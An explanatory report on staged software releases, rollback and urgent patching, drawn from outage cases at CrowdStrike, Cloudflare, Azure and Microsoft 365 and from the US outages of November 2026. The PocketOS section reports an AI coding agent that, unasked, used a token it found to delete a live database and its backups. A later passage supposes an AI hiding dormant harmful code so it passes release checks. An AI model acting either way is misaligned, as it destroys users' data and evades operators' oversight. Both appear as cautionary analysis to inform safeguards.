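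The three stages take three hours in total. Waiting a full day at each would raise the final figure in the bottom row from 11% to 93%, but every release would then take three days. That is a long delay to avoid a fault that causes about one failure an hour across 10,000 machines, which the service may be able to tolerate. The delay could be intolerable for a security patch, and a later section covers the pressure to skip stages in that case.

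Real machines also fail for unrelated reasons, so one failure shouldn't stop a release. Suppose healthy machines fail at a rate of 0.5% per hour and the faulty change raises the rate to 1.5%. In 300 machine-hours, the operator would expect 1.5 failures without the fault and 4.5 with it. If the tools halt a release at four failures, they would catch the fault about 66% of the time and wrongly halt about 7% of healthy releases. At 300 releases a day, Azure would get around 20 false alarms daily. With 1,200 machine-hours and a threshold of 12 failures, the tools would catch the fault about 95% of the time and wrongly halt about 2% of healthy releases.

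All of this assumes a constant failure rate, which some faults don't have. If a program leaks memory and crashes after 32 hours, watching 10,000 machines for an hour won't reveal the crash; only a longer wait will. A fault can also appear just after the tools have marked a stage healthy, as in the Azure Front Door outage described in the next section. A fault triggered only by a particular input has a failure rate of zero until that input arrives. Google's quota code had such a fault in 2025, and the code reached every region before anything ran the faulty part.

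### CrowdStrike's outage of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. New versions of the program, which it calls the sensor, go through staged testing, and customers can choose to stay a version or two behind. CrowdStrike also sends out smaller files of detection content, which tell the sensor what suspicious behaviour to look for. Before the outage, it sent those files to all its customers at once, including those who had chosen an older sensor.

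CrowdStrike's root-cause report of August 2024 traces the failure to a sensor version released that February. That version added a type of detection rule with 21 input fields, but the code that ran the rules supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first because the sensor never tried to read field 21. CrowdStrike's tests and the first four rules, released in March and April, accepted any value in that field.

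On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules of this type, and one of them required a specific value in field 21. A program called the Content Validator had passed both rules because it was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, less than 1% of those in use. Withdrawing the file protected only the machines that had not yet received it. Someone had to start many of the others in a recovery mode and delete the file. The number of Windows sensors online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

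A trial group would almost certainly have prevented most of this. The fault crashed machines soon after they loaded the file, so releasing the file to even ten machines and waiting a few minutes should have revealed the fault. Those machines would have needed to run Windows with a recent sensor, because other operating systems and older sensors were unaffected.

CrowdStrike has since begun releasing detection content in stages. New rules go to a trial group and then to wider groups, and the company can withdraw them if crashes, false detections or slowdowns appear. Customers also have more control over when they receive the content. CrowdStrike made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and made its build tools check that the number of fields matches. These checks prevent a repeat of this crash, and the staged releases also limit how many machines an unforeseen fault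 can reach.

### Why configuration and data skip the stages

CrowdStrike's detection rules, Cloudflare's firewall rule and bot-detection file, and Google's policy record all went out faster than the same company's program code. There are real reasons for this:

- Security rules lose value while they wait, because attackers don't wait.
- Some data has to match everywhere. If half of a company's regions have a new quota and half have the old one, the same request may succeed in one place and fail in another.
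- Some files change too often for a slow release. Cloudflare rebuilt its bot-detection file every five minutes, so a 12-hour wait would have left 144 newer versions in the queue.
- Engineers tend to think of data as safer than code, since nobody is changing the program.

The last reason is wrong, because data determines which parts of a program run. The others justify shortening the stages but not skipping them. Cloudflare could have sent each bot-detection file to 1% of its servers for one minute before releasing it to the rest. The newer software stopped when it tried to load the November 2025 file, so a minute would probably have been enough to reveal the problem.

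Cloudflare's repair programme, "Code Orange: Fail Small", requires teams to define what counts as a healthy configuration release, how the release will expand, and what happens if it fails. It also covers how software should respond if bad data still reaches it. For example, a traffic server that receives an unusable bot-detection file can keep using the previous file or let requests through without a bot score, instead of returning error pages.

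The company now releases most of its internal configuration changes gradually. The rest deserve more attention, because an AI agent or a hurried engineer may find it quicker to use a path without gradual release. A gradual release also does not necessarily stop automatically when something goes wrong. During the address withdrawals of February 2026, engineers had to notice the problem and stop the process themselves.

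A staged release also depends on the software that enforces the stages. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* describes how that software failed in September 2020 at Azure Active Directory, which handles sign-in for Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft normally sent changes to a validation group without customer data, and then to four more groups over several days. A latent defect in the release system made it send one update to all the groups at once. Engineers noticed the problem within five minutes, but the automatic rollback also failed because the release system's records were corrupt. They had to restore the service configuration by hand, and finished about two and a half hours after the trouble began.

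Changes to release tools therefore belong in the strictest class. A second limit outside the tool would also help. For example, servers could reject an update unless a separate system confirms that it is their turn.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, a change that had gone through every stage caused a Microsoft 365 outage. Most users of Exchange Online, the email service behind Outlook, could not reach their mailboxes, and the outage also disrupted Teams, SharePoint, Copilot and other services. The impact lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 UTC the next, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

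The fault was in a fix Microsoft had written for its own gateway servers, which carry traffic between users and Microsoft 365. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the company began releasing the fix in July and widened the release over several weeks without seeing problems. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final account published on 20 November, calls the fault a latent defect in Windows specific to Exchange Online's configuration.

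The defect caused lock contention, which iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* describes as many tasks queuing for one shared resource, so that work stalls while they wait. The defect was worse on newer machines because they have more processor cores, which let more tasks compete for the resource at once. Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker machines with fewer cores, and different traffic. The live release must have reached the newer machines too, but it didn't put them under enough load to reveal the defect.

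#### From one server to the next

Microsoft names three conditions that together exposed the defect. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* gives more of the final report's sequence:

1. Nearly 14% of gateway capacity was out of service while Microsoft deployed its latest service version. With traffic unchanged, the remaining servers would each carry about 16% more than usual, because 1 ÷ 0.86 is 1.16.
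2. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams requests time out. Teams traffic automatically moved to the gateway that Exchange Online used.
3. About 15 hours later, North American traffic reached its daily peak, and servers began to stop responding.
4. Traffic management moved their users to servers that still worked. That increased the load on those servers, and they failed in the same way.
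5. When North American capacity ran out, the traffic moved to other regions, and the disruption followed it.

At the lowest point, reached in less than two hours, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive. If total traffic stayed the same and only a fifth of the servers were left, each would have faced five times its normal load, which might well have overwhelmed even a server without the defect.

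Redirecting traffic away from a broken server is normally a good safeguard, because traffic doesn't cause most breakdowns. Here the load caused the breakdown, so each redirection made another server more likely to fail.

Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of capacity units across several regions, and the boundaries between them should have contained the damage. They didn't, "due to a separate issue". iTnews notes that Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible, did not explain this issue in his summary of the preliminary report. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), written after the final report, also describes a separate containment mechanism that failed. Without that second failure, the July defect might have caused a regional outage instead of a worldwide one.

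#### What changed between the two reports

The final report replaced a preliminary one of 15 November, and press accounts of the two differ on several points:

| Point | Preliminary report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Why 14% of capacity was missing | An "unrelated issue" the day before | Planned maintenance during a deployment |
| Why Teams traffic moved | A failover that is part of normal operations | An automatic failover after a routing problem |
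| Peak traffic | The time at which the failure happened | One of the conditions that triggered it |
| Which servers were over 80% unresponsive | Gateway servers in general | Gateway servers in North America |

The missing capacity matters most for designing a release process because it came from Microsoft's own deployment, and Microsoft controlled the timing. Replacing software in batches takes machines out of service, so a staged release of one change can create the shortage that exposes a fault in another. Release tools could check spare capacity before each batch and pause near the daily peak. However, Microsoft says that the reduced capacity would not have caused an outage by itself, and that all three conditions together were within normal limits for a healthy gateway.

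The reports disagree less about whether AI was involved. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) quotes Microsoft's statement on X that the cause was "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that the company ruled out the use of AI tools, while Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage* mentions only AI agents. The outage is therefore not evidence that AI-written changes are riskier.

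#### Why the stages found nothing

A long run without failures is evidence that a change is safe only under the conditions in which the servers ran. Suppose 1,000 servers run a change for 100 days, or 2.4 million server-hours, without a failure. An operator can then be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 1.25 per million server-hours. But if a fault appears only at a level of load that never occurred, another thousand servers or another month would have done almost nothing to reveal it.

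The failures were also not independent. When one server's failure makes the next more likely, even rare failures can add up to an outage. The earlier table suggests that faults which escape staged release tend to be mild, but that holds only if machines fail independently.

The one early warning came in the 15 hours between the Teams shift and the main outage, when isolated servers began to fail in some regions, according to *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* by Information Age, which obtained the preliminary report. A monitoring system would have had difficulty linking those failures to the July fix. Even Gandalf's slower analysis looks back only 30 days, and Microsoft has not said whether the gateway team used Gandalf.

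Engineers received a high-priority alert at about 16:20 UTC, but it took them until 19:20 to establish that the remaining servers were overloaded because so many others had failed, not because overall traffic had risen. Lamanna said that the normal rollback tools and feature flags could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier, so engineers wrote an update that restored the old behaviour. According to El Cronista, each server then had to be removed from service, restarted, updated, restarted again and returned to service. Servers that came back too early were overwhelmed again by waiting traffic (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

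The outage is a strong reason not to treat a completed staged release as proof that a change is safe. Staging still caught 155 critical failures at Azure in eight months, so the outage is little reason to abandon it. To catch a fault like this one, engineers could also test the conditions a change will run under, by sending considerably more traffic than usual at the daily peak to a few updated servers, including some with the newest hardware. If those servers stall, only a small share of users will notice. Microsoft might have found the July defect this way, although nobody outside the company can tell how much extra load that would have taken.

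Such a test also wouldn't help much against a change designed to stay dormant during the release. The July fix lay dormant by accident, but an AI system trying to get harmful code through a staged release could make it run only on a certain date, or only for a customer outside the trial group, so that health checks looked normal at every stage.

Permanent limits on the spread of failures protect against both kinds of dormant fault, because they don't depend on finding the fault first. Windows Central reports that Microsoft plans to shrink its failure zones, divide up gateway capacity and change how Teams traffic moves when something breaks. Microsoft is also working on load shedding, in which overloaded servers refuse some requests to keep answering the rest. According to 365Fanatic, the work runs into 2027, and some of it had no completion date when the final report came out.

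## Stopping and reversing a bad change

Once a staged release reveals a fault, operators still have to stop it and restore the service. Four controls can help, listed here in the order an operator usually needs them:

| Control | Who or what triggers it | Typical time | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic halt | The release tools, when health measurements get worse | Seconds to minutes | A fault that appears while the tools are watching |
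| Kill switch | An engineer or an alarm | Seconds to an hour | A switch prepared in advance, and knowing which feature to turn off |
| Return to the last version known to work | The release tools or an engineer | Minutes to hours | A stored version that really works, and a way to deliver it |
| Keeping the previous settings | The program that receives the new ones | Almost immediate | A program that recognises bad settings and still has the old ones |

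An automatic halt protects only the machines that the change hasn't reached. The others still have the faulty version, so a halt normally leads to a rollback to the previous version.

A kill switch turns off one feature and leaves the rest of the release in place. That helps when only one change in a release is bad, or when the old version is no longer usable. A kill switch can still be slow; Google's took about 40 minutes in June 2025. It also works only if the program checks it before running the faulty code. Engineers should regularly test the program with the feature turned off, because it may not have run that way for months.

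### The Azure Front Door outage of 29 October 2025

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that receives web traffic at more than 200 locations around the world and passes it to customers' applications. It failed from 15:45 UTC on 29 October until 00:05 the next day, according to Microsoft's preliminary review, which Netwrix (2025) reproduces. Front Door already had staged releases, health checks and a stored version to restore.

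Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* why Microsoft's safeguards didn't prevent the outage. Customers expect a change to their settings to reach the whole network within five to ten minutes. Microsoft sent each change through two small trial stages, then to progressively larger parts of the network. Before each step, it checked errors and response times and rechecked the previous stage. When a release finished, the system saved the new settings as the "last known good" version for automatic rollback.

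On 29 October, a series of customer changes went through two different versions of the software that translates settings for the servers. The result was data that the servers couldn't handle safely:

1. The servers loaded the new settings and began using them for new requests.
2. They reported that they were healthy, so the release continued through every stage.
3. The system saved the faulty settings as the last known good version.
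4. The servers then cleared old settings from memory in the background. A latent defect in the way they counted which settings were still in use made them crash.

The crash therefore came after the last health check. Tiwari and colleagues don't give the length of the delay. *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure*, a blog post, puts it at six minutes or more, but cites no source and gets the year of the outage wrong. If the first servers had crashed while the tools were still checking them, the release should have stopped there.

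In its preliminary review, Microsoft instead said that a software defect had let the deployment bypass the safety checks. The later account is more detailed and probably more reliable. If it is right, stricter enforcement of the same checks wouldn't have helped, because they ran too early to detect the problem.

### How long a health check must wait

A health check must wait longer than the fault takes to appear. Suppose a release goes to 1%, 10%, 50% and then all of the servers, with three minutes between steps, and monitoring covers every server that has the change. A fault that takes two minutes to appear will show up while the release is at 1%. One that takes five minutes will show up at 10%, and one that takes 12 minutes will show up after every server has the change.

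In the five-minute case, halting the rollout isn't enough, because the second group of servers already has the change and will crash three minutes later unless a rollback reaches them first.

Nobody knows how long an unknown fault will take to appear. Operators can wait longer or make the fault appear sooner, and Microsoft did both. It added stages and lengthened the waits, so a change took about 45 minutes to reach the whole network. It also made the servers fully process new settings before reporting that they were healthy, so that bad data would show within ten seconds at each stage.

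Where possible, making faults appear sooner is the better remedy, because it doesn't slow every other release. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the time for a change to reach the whole network had fallen to about 20 minutes.

Some faults take too long for any ordinary observation period. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a database configuration change to Privileged Identity Management, which gives administrators temporary access to powerful roles. The change passed several stages without errors and reached a busier group of servers late on Friday 19 December 2025. Customers began to have trouble on Monday morning, about 58 hours later. (A quiet weekend may have hidden the fault, though Microsoft doesn't say so.)

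The system should also wait before replacing the stored version. If it replaces that version as soon as a release finishes, a fault that appears later may already be in the version engineers need for the rollback. Keeping several versions of different ages is safer. Microsoft has made it possible to return to any earlier saved version with one click. It has also moved some of its own critical services to separate servers that run on day-old settings, and a one-day delay would have been more than enough on 29 October.

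### Why the return took hours

Microsoft blocked further configuration changes at 17:30 and began the rollback at 17:40, according to a timeline relayed by TierZero (2025), a software vendor. Full recovery came almost six and a half hours later. TierZero credits saved versions of the configuration that Microsoft could restore "without manual surgery", but the newest version contained the fault. The *Technical Autopsy* says engineers removed the customers' faulty settings from that version by hand, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

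Restarting the servers took much of the time. When the main process on each server crashed, it took down the worker processes that served traffic. Restarting a server from its local copy of the settings would have taken about an hour, but another defect made the system discard those copies. The servers had to fetch and translate the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers again, which took about four and a half hours, more than half of the outage. Engineers also had to bring traffic back gradually to avoid overloading the restarted servers.

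Microsoft has since changed the system so that one customer's bad settings no longer make it discard everyone else's. It also planned to have servers load only the busiest customers' settings at first, which would cut the worst-case recovery time to under ten minutes.

### Programs that keep their previous settings

The outage would probably have been much smaller if the workers had kept serving traffic after the main process crashed. Microsoft says the workers now do this, using the last settings that worked.

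It has also added a process called Food Taster to every server, which loads new settings first and handles no customer traffic. If Food Taster crashes or rejects the settings, the rest of the server never receives them. In a January 2026 drill, engineers sent it deliberately faulty settings. Food Taster crashed as intended, the system halted the update within about five seconds, and customer traffic was unaffected.

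This protects against settings that a program can't load. It doesn't help with a firewall rule that loads without error but blocks every visitor, or with a fault that appears only under heavy traffic. A program that rejects its new settings should also raise an alarm, or it may run on old ones for weeks without anyone noticing.

Old settings can also be dangerous. If a change removes a former employee's access, a server that keeps the previous settings will still let that person in. For permissions, it may be better to refuse requests once the stored settings pass a set age.

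The program also needs a limit on how long it tries to get new settings. A later edition of Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes gateways that connected customers' own networks to Azure. During an update on 30 September 2026, some restarted and couldn't fetch their settings. Azure marked them healthy too early and then updated their standby partners, so some customers lost their connection. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, the gateways loaded their stored settings and reconnected. A shorter wait would have helped these customers but would also make gateways fall back on outdated routes more often.

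### The nine-second deletion of April 2026

Rollback can restore a program or a setting, but it can't restore data unless a copy exists. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. The founder wrote an account the next day, when he didn't know whether he would get the data back (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The hosting company, Railway, gave its own account after recovering the data (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

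The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to. It searched for an access token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions across the whole account.

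The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface that programs use to send the company commands. Railway then deleted the volume, which held the live data, without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. He restored the service from a three-month-old copy. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars they had booked, but the rental firms had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

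Railway recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports. Abdelwahab says that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Crane says every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. They agree that the token involved could do far more than its task required.

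Crane quotes a "confession" in which the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The deletion request, which appears in both accounts, is better evidence. It identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so an operator shown it in a per-command prompt might not have recognised the live database either.

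According to Crane, the project's rules and Cursor's own both included instructions for the agent to avoid destructive commands, but these didn't help. He concludes that the API and the token system have to enforce such limits, and the case supports that conclusion.

### Safeguards for deletion

Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out at once. The company has now added the delay to the API. An earlier post by Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how a delayed deletion works:

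1. The system checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second proof of identity if they have set one up.
2. It marks the volume for deletion and emails the administrators.
3. It waits 48 hours for somebody to cancel.
4. If nobody does, it deletes the data permanently.

In the simplified code in that post, a request that didn't ask for a delay, or that lacked certain details about the user, led to immediate deletion. It isn't clear whether the agent's request took that path. Either way, the default when information is missing should be a delay or a refusal.

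The waiting period has to be long enough for someone to notice that the data is missing. Rental firms would notice a missing booking system within hours, but nobody may open a payroll database until the end of the month. Blocking access at the start of the period makes the loss visible sooner, though only to people who try to use the data. With a two-day wait, a deletion requested on Friday afternoon would become permanent on Sunday afternoon, when a small company may have nobody reading email. Longer waits use more storage, and a company may have a legal duty to erase personal data promptly, so one period won't suit all data.

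Backups need separate credentials, so that a token that can delete the live data cannot alter or delete the backups. They should be stored in another account and preferably another location. In the Terraform deletion of February 2026, the automatic backups that the operator could see disappeared with the database. Engineers should test that they can restore a backup and check how old it is. PocketOS could restore its old copy but was still missing three months of bookings.

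A deletion lock blocks deletion of a resource until someone removes the lock. If the agent's token can remove it, the lock only adds a step. Removing it should require a credential that the agent can't obtain, even from a forgotten file on the operator's computer.

### Whether a reversal should need approval

Requiring approval before every rollback would lengthen outages. If all users are affected and the approver takes ten minutes to respond, the wait uses almost a fifth of the downtime allowed in a year at 99.99% availability. The previous version has usually been approved already, and it has run on the live service.

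A needless rollback also does fairly little harm, since it mostly delays a feature. Suppose it does as much harm as one minute of full outage, and waiting for approval adds ten minutes of full outage if the new release is at fault. Rolling back at once is then better whenever the chance that the release is at fault exceeds one in 11, or about 9%. Engineers would normally want much more confidence than that before naming a cause.

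The outage of Privileged Identity Management in December 2025 shows why engineers shouldn't wait for a diagnosis before reversing a change. Engineers began to roll back the configuration change eight and a half hours after the trouble started, although they hadn't linked it to the outage. Service was back to normal less than two hours later. They had also added capacity, so the rollback may not have been the only reason service recovered. Cloudflare's engineers also spent over two hours on diagnosis in November 2025.

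But a rollback can do harm, and sometimes there is nothing useful to go back to:

- **Changed data formats.** Suppose an online shop's new checkout code stores each address in five fields instead of one. After an hour of orders, the old code can't read the newest addresses. Engineers can avoid this by first releasing code that reads both formats, and starting to write the new one only when they no longer expect to return to older code.
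- **Old defects.** The previous version may contain the same fault, or the change may be too old for the normal tools to reverse quickly, as in the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026.
- **Sudden load.** In February 2026, Microsoft repaired one Azure fault, and a surge of traffic then overwhelmed the service that manages programs' identities. Adding capacity twice didn't help. Engineers removed all traffic and let it back in over an hour and 40 minutes.

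Automatic repairs can also respond to the wrong signal. On 29 September 2026, an Azure service in Sweden restarted any server that couldn't connect to its database. The database was healthy, but the servers had run out of network connections. Each restart left fewer servers to handle requests, and the service began to recover only when engineers changed the health check.

These cases justify conditions on automatic rollback, but not a committee to approve each one. When people approve a change, they can also approve its reversal and confirm that the old version can read any data the new one writes. If it can, the tools can roll back without further approval. When time allows, the rollback should start with a small group of servers. In the gateway incident of 30 September 2026, Microsoft engineers tried the rollback in one region and finished the rest within an hour.

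A new repair is different because nobody has tested it. On 9 October 2025, three weeks before the larger Front Door outage, automatic protection stopped faulty data from reaching the servers. Engineers then began a manual clean-up, which bypassed that protection and triggered a latent defect. The failure rate peaked at about 17% in Africa and 6% in Europe, according to Microsoft's preliminary review, reproduced in Boltrics' *Intermittent issues in Business Central and scanning* (2025). Microsoft now puts clean-up work through the same stages and health checks as any other change.

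A reversal that destroys data should also need a second person's approval. Restoring yesterday's backup, for example, erases every order placed since, unless engineers save those orders first.

An AI agent can safely be allowed to halt its own release. The release tools should select the version to restore, because an agent could otherwise restore one with a known security hole. One engineer, Abdelwahab, has the impression that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse, and the PocketOS deletion did begin as an attempt to fix something else.

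### Reversal tools that fail with the service

Engineers need to be able to reach kill switches and rollback tools during an outage. The Stack reported that administrators had trouble opening several of Microsoft's management tools during the outage of 29 October 2025. The Azure Portal, the website where customers manage their Azure services, relied on Front Door. Microsoft moved the portal to another route at 17:26, 101 minutes after the outage began, according to TierZero's timeline.

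Moving traffic back to its normal route is also risky. On 9 October, Microsoft had also moved the portal's traffic away from Front Door. It began moving the traffic back that evening, and a second outage started four minutes later, according to a copy of Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025).

The same problem can affect logins, internet addresses, the release system and the place where the old version is stored. For example, administrators use Privileged Identity Management to get the permissions they need for repairs. If it fails and they have no other way to get those permissions, they may be unable to reverse a change to an unrelated service.

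Operators therefore need an emergency login and a second route to the servers, and neither should rely on the service they may have to repair. The rollback tool should also run separately from that service, with its own copy of the old version. An AI agent that can change the service shouldn't hold the credentials for any of these.

Operators also need to practise switching to the alternatives they would use in an outage. In February 2026, Microsoft simulated the complete loss of Front Door and reported that its critical services switched to their alternatives without disrupting traffic.

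## Approving urgent security patches

Trial groups, observation periods and tests with the live configuration all delay a change. The delay usually does little harm. Customers can wait a day for a new checkout page, for example. Delaying a security patch, however, leaves open a weakness that attackers could use to break in. An organisation that hurries will close it sooner, but may skip the checks that prevent outages.

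Attackers exploit the delay. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in November 2026 that they mostly target "known, unfixed issues", but with much greater speed and scale (Phillips, 2026, *National intelligence director*). AI tools also find weaknesses faster than many organisations can repair them. SC Media's *AI identifying weakness is only part of challenge* reports that Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA), has warned of this gap. He said that much of today's technology is outdated or unsupported, or has too few people to patch it.

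### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

The best-documented outage of this kind came 17 days after Cloudflare's bot-detection failure. That week, the developers of React, a popular tool for building websites, had disclosed a flaw in React Server Components. Attackers could use it to run their own code on a server without logging in. React's team gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to TechInformed (2025).

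Cloudflare (2025) describes how it tried to protect customers who had not yet patched their own sites. Its firewall holds the contents of each web request in memory while checking for attacks. Engineers were raising the limit on how much it holds per request from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, the default in a common React framework, and released this change gradually.

During the release, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, and it didn't affect customer traffic, so they turned it off with a kill switch. The kill switch took its settings from Cloudflare's global configuration system, which updated every server within seconds. The company was already reviewing that system because of the November outage.

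The fault was in how the older version of Cloudflare's traffic software handled the kill switch. Each firewall rule has an action, such as "block" or "log". The testing tool depended on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. Engineers followed the standard procedure and had used the kill switch several times before, but never on an "execute" rule. The software correctly skipped the rule, but then tried to fill in the rule's results in a record that didn't exist because the rule hadn't run. The request failed, and the visitor saw a blank page. The defect had been in the code for years, though the newer version of the software didn't have it.

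The switch-off began at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts fired at 08:50, engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back at 09:12. The outage affected customers who were on the older software and used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, so the 25-minute outage did as much harm as a full outage of about seven minutes (0.28 × 25). If the switch-off had gone to 1% of servers first and stayed there for 25 minutes, the harm would have been equivalent to about four seconds of full outage. Almost every request to the affected sites failed at once, so a trial on those servers would have revealed the fault almost immediately.

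A non-urgent cleanup caused the outage, not the urgent change, which went out in stages. The cleanup turned off an unused internal tool. Because the instruction went to every server, the cleanup should have been in one of the strictest classes, though it's easy to see why it looked harmless.

In its December 2025 repair plan, Cloudflare says near-instant worldwide changes are often useful but "rarely necessary". A kill switch should work quickly when it stops harm that is already happening. The testing tool wasn't harming anyone, so it could have waited for a gradual release or stayed broken for a day. Speed did help with the repair, which took only a minute to reach the network, but most of the 25 minutes had already passed by then. Cloudflare says that in both outages its own security controls kept engineers from tools they needed.

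### The US outages of November 2026

A year later, many people suspected that rushed patches had caused a much larger group of failures. Within a week of 12 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, the NSA and Apple, among others. The Washington Sun reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that hurried fixes for AI-found flaws were to blame. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the private talks. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that its publisher, The Next Web, had not verified the report. According to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), a congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were pushing through many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for".

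The evidence that a rushed patch was involved is strongest for the NSA, whose internal network for classified information went down on 17 November. The agency's statement mentioned only a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". But Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, said on television the same day that some systems had not come back up as expected after engineers patched PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* gives both statements and reports that AI helped find the flaws. AI's role is less certain than the patching. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that one source told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that Clayton was right about PHP, but that the site said it was still unknown whether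 AI or people had found the flaw.

The timing doesn't suggest that the patch had to go in within the hour. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had issued an urgent warning about the PHP flaws on 21 October, 27 days before the outage. After that long, another hour with a trial group would have added little to the exposure. However, the NSA hasn't said when it began patching or how it released the patches, so it may have used a trial group without finding the fault.

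JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug in on-premise hardware systems" for the disruption to transactions on 16 November and said there was no sign of a cyber cause, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an FBI official, cited by Fox Business, traced the disruption to software the bank had released earlier that day. A bad change was therefore probably the cause, but it may not have been a security patch.

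Two people have more openly linked the banks' trouble to patching. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini (2026, *'A failure of implementation'*) that botched patches were linked to both the NSA outage and the "banking outages". In an interview quoted by Phillips (2026, *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that patching may cause "a glitch" and that "JP Morgan went in". Neither runs the bank's systems, but the bank's explanation doesn't rule out a patch, since a patch can contain a bug or expose an old one.

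Rushed patches do not appear to have caused the other two large outages. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* describes how a contractor for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, was replacing copper lines with fibre when a router being replaced flooded others with traffic. The FAA stopped departures nationwide for over four hours. Microsoft's outage came from the gateway fix that it had begun releasing in July (see the section on staged release).

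On 18 November, Clayton told a House of Representatives committee that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", not a coordinated attack. A congressman repeatedly asked whether internal updates had caused the NSA outage. Clayton answered that there was no sign of outside interference, though on television the day before he had blamed patching, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*.

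His testimony is compatible with the Washington Sun's report for at least some of the outages, because two organisations hurrying to install patches can have separate outages for the same reason. But Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that only the NSA outage had been explicitly and publicly tied to AI. A rushed patch for an AI-found flaw is therefore a likely cause of that outage and a possible cause of JPMorgan's, but a poor explanation for the week's outages as a whole.

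### A growing queue of repairs

There is better evidence that the number of repairs has grown. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, roughly eight times the 170 or so fixed a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Stanciuc cites. Bank of America said in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, Forlini reports.

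One update can contain hundreds of fixes, so an eightfold rise in fixes doesn't mean eight times as many approvals. The approver still makes one decision, but about a much larger change. They often can't read the code, since software companies may supply a patch ready to install with only a short description. Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, told Forlini, "The person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." The list of dependents described earlier would help here too.

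Not every patch is equally urgent. About 100,000 flaws became public in 2026, and attackers were using 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%, according to a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck quoted in *Bank Regulators Probe JPMorgan Chase Outage as AI-Driven Patching Strains Systems* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics. The true share is probably higher, because some attacks go unnoticed and others haven't happened yet. Even so, an organisation that treats every patch as an emergency will mostly rush to fix flaws that nobody is attacking.

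Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers the disruption a necessary phase. He told Forlini that the discovery and patching of flaws would probably follow a "bell curve", rising and then falling as companies repair the underlying problems. He compared the disruption to closing a cracked bridge, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse. Bessent similarly compared the outages to a sore arm after a vaccine.

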